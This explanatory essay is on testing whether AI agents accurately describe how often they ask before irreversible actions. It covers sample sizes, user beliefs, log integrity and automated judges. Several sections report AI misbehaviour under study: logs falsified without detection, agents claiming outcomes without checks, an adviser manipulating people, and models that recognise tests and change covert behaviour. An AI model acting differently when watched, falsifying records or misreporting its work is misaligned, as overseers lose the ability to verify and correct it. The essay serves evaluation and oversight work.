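A score also needs a baseline, such as the simple rule that Zeng and colleagues required models to beat. In the 40-case example, the baseline is a constant forecast of 75%, and the agent scores worse. The comparison slightly favours the baseline because the tester calculated the 75% from the same 40 cases. A fairer test would take the constant from earlier cases.

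An agent that states good probabilities may still not act sensibly. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026) gave agents fabricated evidence about things nobody could know. The evidence moved their stated probability by 3 points but their decisions by 48. A tester who checks only stated probabilities would miss such a change.

### How much 40 cases can show

The agent asked in 30 of the 40 sampled cases, but its true rate of asking could differ from 75%. The Wilson method, a standard way to calculate a confidence interval for a proportion, gives a 95% interval of roughly 60% to 86%. The agent's claim of 95% falls outside this interval. If the claim were true, only about 2 in 100,000 samples of 40 cases would show the agent asking 30 times or fewer.

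Confirming a high rate takes far more cases than refuting one. If the agent had asked in 38 of the 40 cases, exactly the 95% it claimed, the interval would still run from about 83% to 99%. If it had asked every time, its true rate could still be as low as 91%. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on one of its models, OpenAI added a similar warning that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

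These intervals also assume that the cases are independent. If all ten failures came from one long session with one confusing instruction, the tester has learned much less than they would from 40 independent cases, and should sample more sessions rather than more actions from the same ones.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that the agent asked for confirmation before 91.0% of the relevant actions in a test. Among critical actions, the rate was 100% for payments and for changes to access permissions, and 99.9% for high-stakes messages. A user who heard only "91%" would worry too much about payments, so a tester should report each kind of action separately. OpenAI says 91.0% is an underestimate because many of the apparent failures were grading errors. It doesn't give the number of cases, so readers can't calculate a confidence interval. It also didn't ask the agent to predict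 these rates, so the test measured the agent's behaviour but not its calibration.

### Controls for self-knowledge

An accurate forecast doesn't prove that an agent knows itself. Suppose the tester splits the 40 cases evenly into four kinds of action and asks the agent about itself and about capable AI agents in general.

| Action | Agent asked in | Its forecast for itself | Its forecast for AI agents in general |
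|---|---|---|---|
| Paying | 9 of 10 | 99% | 90% |
| Sending an email | 8 of 10 | 97% | 80% |
| Deleting a file | 7 of 10 | 93% | 75% |
| Publishing a post | 6 of 10 | 91% | 65% |

The agent's forecasts for itself have a correlation of 0.99 with its behaviour, but its forecasts for AI agents in general correlate equally well and are closer to the true rates. Both sets of forecasts may only reflect a general pattern, that assistants tend to be more careful with money than with posts. The tester should also ask other models about themselves. If their answers predict this agent's behaviour as well as its own answers do, as Blandfort and Pawar found in their tests, the tester has no reason to credit the agent with special knowledge of itself.

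The correlation here may be meaningless. With ten cases of each kind, an agent that had a 75% chance of asking before every kind of action would typically produce counts that differ by about this much. To allow for such noise, Blandfort and Pawar compare each correlation with the highest one achievable, and drop a comparison if the behaviour is too noisy or too constant to predict. Even a low correlation is a good result if it is close to this maximum, but if it is far below, the forecasts missed something predictable.

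When nobody has measured an agent yet, the average measured behaviour of other models may be a better guide than the agent's predictions about itself. In the same study's controls, this average predicted a model's behaviour with a correlation of +0.53, more than twice that of the model's best predictions about itself. It worked poorly for one of the two tests of agents breaking company policies, where models differed most, so it can't replace measuring the agent.

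### What users come to believe

A true statement can still give users a false belief. "I usually ask before irreversible actions" is true of an agent that asks 75% of the time, but a user may take it to mean "always". The tester therefore has to measure what users conclude from the statement as well as how often the agent asks.

*Trust in Automation*, a 2004 review by John Lee and Katrina See, used "calibration" for the match between a person's trust in a system and what the system can do, and "resolution" for how finely trust follows differences in capability. Someone who trusts an agent equally with a draft and a bank transfer has poor resolution, even if their trust is right on average, like a forecaster who always says 75%. Lee and See expected people to judge a system from information about its performance, process and purpose. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich observe that earlier researchers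 could assume a designer had chosen this information, whereas an agent now writes much of it about itself.

A simple experiment would ask users to estimate the agent's autonomy level before and after they read its statement, then subtract the actual level from each estimate. Suppose an agent runs at level 4, where it works alone but needs approval for consequential actions, and truthfully tells 100 users, "I ask before I delete files". The results might look like this.

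| Users' belief | Before the statement | After the statement |
|---|---|---|
| Level 3 or lower (underestimate) | 20 | 50 |
| Level 4 (correct) | 50 | 45 |
| Level 5 (overestimate) | 30 | 5 |

In this hypothetical result, the statement corrects most of the users who thought the agent never asks. But many others conclude that the agent asks them about everything, so more people are wrong than before. A better version would add what the agent does without asking, and the tester could try it on another group.

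A comparison group should answer the questions twice without reading any statement, because being asked can change people's answers. Questions about particular actions, such as "Will it send this email without asking you?", are safer than ratings of how autonomous the agent seems. Pauketat and colleagues define autonomy as the capacity to self-govern, which can't be checked against the agent's settings. If users answer with probabilities, the tester can calculate Brier scores for them as well as for the agent. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* advises testers to teach participants how to use the probability scale and how the scoring works. It also warns that converting an ordinary confidence rating to a number between 0 and 1 doesn't make it a probability.

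Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich describe a recent user study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues in which an interface designed to help people find an agent's errors improved their confidence more than their accuracy. A tester who asked only whether users felt well informed would have counted the interface as a success.

Statements can also have lasting side effects. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) tested warnings that exposed an AI adviser's manipulative tactics, and found that they reduced how far the adviser shifted people's beliefs. But people who had seen the warnings still rated its advice lower than people who hadn't (d = 0.34 to 0.51), even after the researchers had told everyone about the adviser's hidden incentive. Since an explanation afterwards may not undo a statement's effect, each version of a statement needs its own group of users.

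The tester should recruit people who have used agents separately from people who have used only chatbots, and report their results separately, because the two kinds of experience differ. All 20 participants in *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) had used ChatGPT, but none had used a comparable agent that could take many kinds of action. The study was also designed to separate complaints that the agent did the work badly from complaints that it went beyond what the user thought they had authorised. Only the second kind concerns autonomy, and a general satisfaction score would mix the two.

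### Incomplete logs

All of these scores depend on the log, which is usually written by the same software that runs the agent. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting that software. In 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5, a widely used program called SWE-agent rejected replies from the model and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. Some of the lost replies contained several tool calls. SWE-agent never carried out these calls, so the log was not missing any actions, but it was missing attempts that a tester would need to see what the agent tried to do without asking first. *Redundant Checks Before Action* (2026) recommends comparing the actions an agent proposes, those the software sends for execution, and their final effects.

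Digital signatures show whether someone changed a record after the software wrote it, but not whether the record was true or complete in the first place. Dai and colleagues made one program falsify its own log in 28 runs, and its security check passed every time. Careful reading is also unreliable. In logs that the researchers had altered in one place, the best model detected about half of the changes, and a panel of people detected 37%.

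A second record, which the researchers kept outside the agent's software, worked much better. Comparing the agent's log with this record exposed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms about additions or changes in 84 unaltered logs. The test covered only coding tasks of at most seven minutes, but the method is easy to apply elsewhere. A tester can compare an office agent's log with the mail server's list of delivered messages, or a shopping agent's log with the bank statement.

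The tester should also find cases by starting from effects, such as deleted files, and working back to see whether the agent asked. Someone who collects only approval prompts will find that the agent asked every time. The report should include cases with missing records too. If eight more deletions had no surviving record of a prompt, the agent asked in between 30 and 38 of 48 cases, or 63% to 79%, which is still below the claimed 95%.

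### Automated judges and tools that trace claims

Reading thousands of log entries by hand is slow, so testers often use a model to judge whether claims are true. The model that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used was too lenient. A person who checked the claims by hand accepted only 29 of the 66 that the model had accepted, and 7 of the 33 that it had rejected. Testers should therefore check a random sample by hand, without seeing the model's verdicts, and use the results to correct its total. If the same model accepted 80 of 100 similar claims and made errors at the same rates, about 39 of the 100 would be true.

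Tools can make the checking faster. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) presents a program that runs beside a coding agent and draws a map of its session. A reviewer can start from a claim in the agent's final message and follow links back to the commands, files and tests behind it. Fixed rules extract the records from the transcript, but a model groups them and decides which evidence supports which claim, so the reviewer should open the original record before relying on a link. The paper demonstrates the program on a data analysis and a coding task, but these demonstrations don't establish how often its links are right. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich list similar tools, including HANSEL, which extracts evidence from web agents' sessions, and TRACER, which ties each claim to the tool result that supports it.

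Claims about results need to link to different evidence from claims about actions. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that 32% of claims in the summaries they analysed concerned an outcome, such as "all tests pass". To confirm that claim, a reviewer needs the test run, not just the edit that was supposed to fix the code. They suggest that software should flag any outcome claim for which the log contains no check.

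### Models that recognise a test

An agent that detects a test may ask more often than it would with a real user, or less often if it concludes that nothing in a simulation has consequences. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) describes both possibilities. According to *The Evaluation Differential* (2026), Anthropic reported that in roughly 9% of transcripts from one evaluation, Claude Opus 4.7 said it was being tested. A model can also recognise a test without saying so.

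How much this changes behaviour is unsettled. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises two experiments. In one, adding or removing such reasoning changed how often models took covert actions. In the other, which used open-weight models, it had at most small effects on their answers. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of one model because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

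It is best to score forecasts against logs of ordinary work, if users have agreed to this. Staged cases should resemble real sessions, including conversation unrelated to the task. *Redundant Checks Before Action* reports fourteen pairs of sessions in which an unrelated earlier exchange changed which actions the agent took, although the task and its permissions were the same. *The Evaluation Differential* proposes restricting the claim when test and real rates differ. If an agent asked in 38 of 40 staged cases but only 30 of 40 real ones, the tester could say only that the agent is well calibrated in tests.

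### When results expire

A test result applies only to one model with one set of tools, instructions and permissions. A statement about present permissions can become false when a user changes a setting. The measured rate at which the model asks may also become inaccurate after a model update or after an operator adds an untested tool.

The tests also change. OpenAI corrected results from a misconfigured health evaluation and updated some of its alignment evaluations within three weeks of publishing its report on GPT-6 Astra. It warns readers not to compare scores directly with those in earlier reports, because its graders, data and policies change over time. A tester should therefore publish the date, model version, tools, permissions and scoring rules with every result, and rerun the same cases whenever the model, tools, permissions or scoring rules change.

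Users of an outside service may not know that the model has changed. *CertClaim* (2026) describes an audit that gives a coding service pairs of tasks that differ in one respect, such as whether a failure occurs partway through. The audit then checks whether how the agent works fits the model the provider claims to use.

A rerun needs enough cases to show a real change. If the agent asked in 30 of 40 cases before an update and 24 of 40 after it, the drop of 15 percentage points could still be due to chance.
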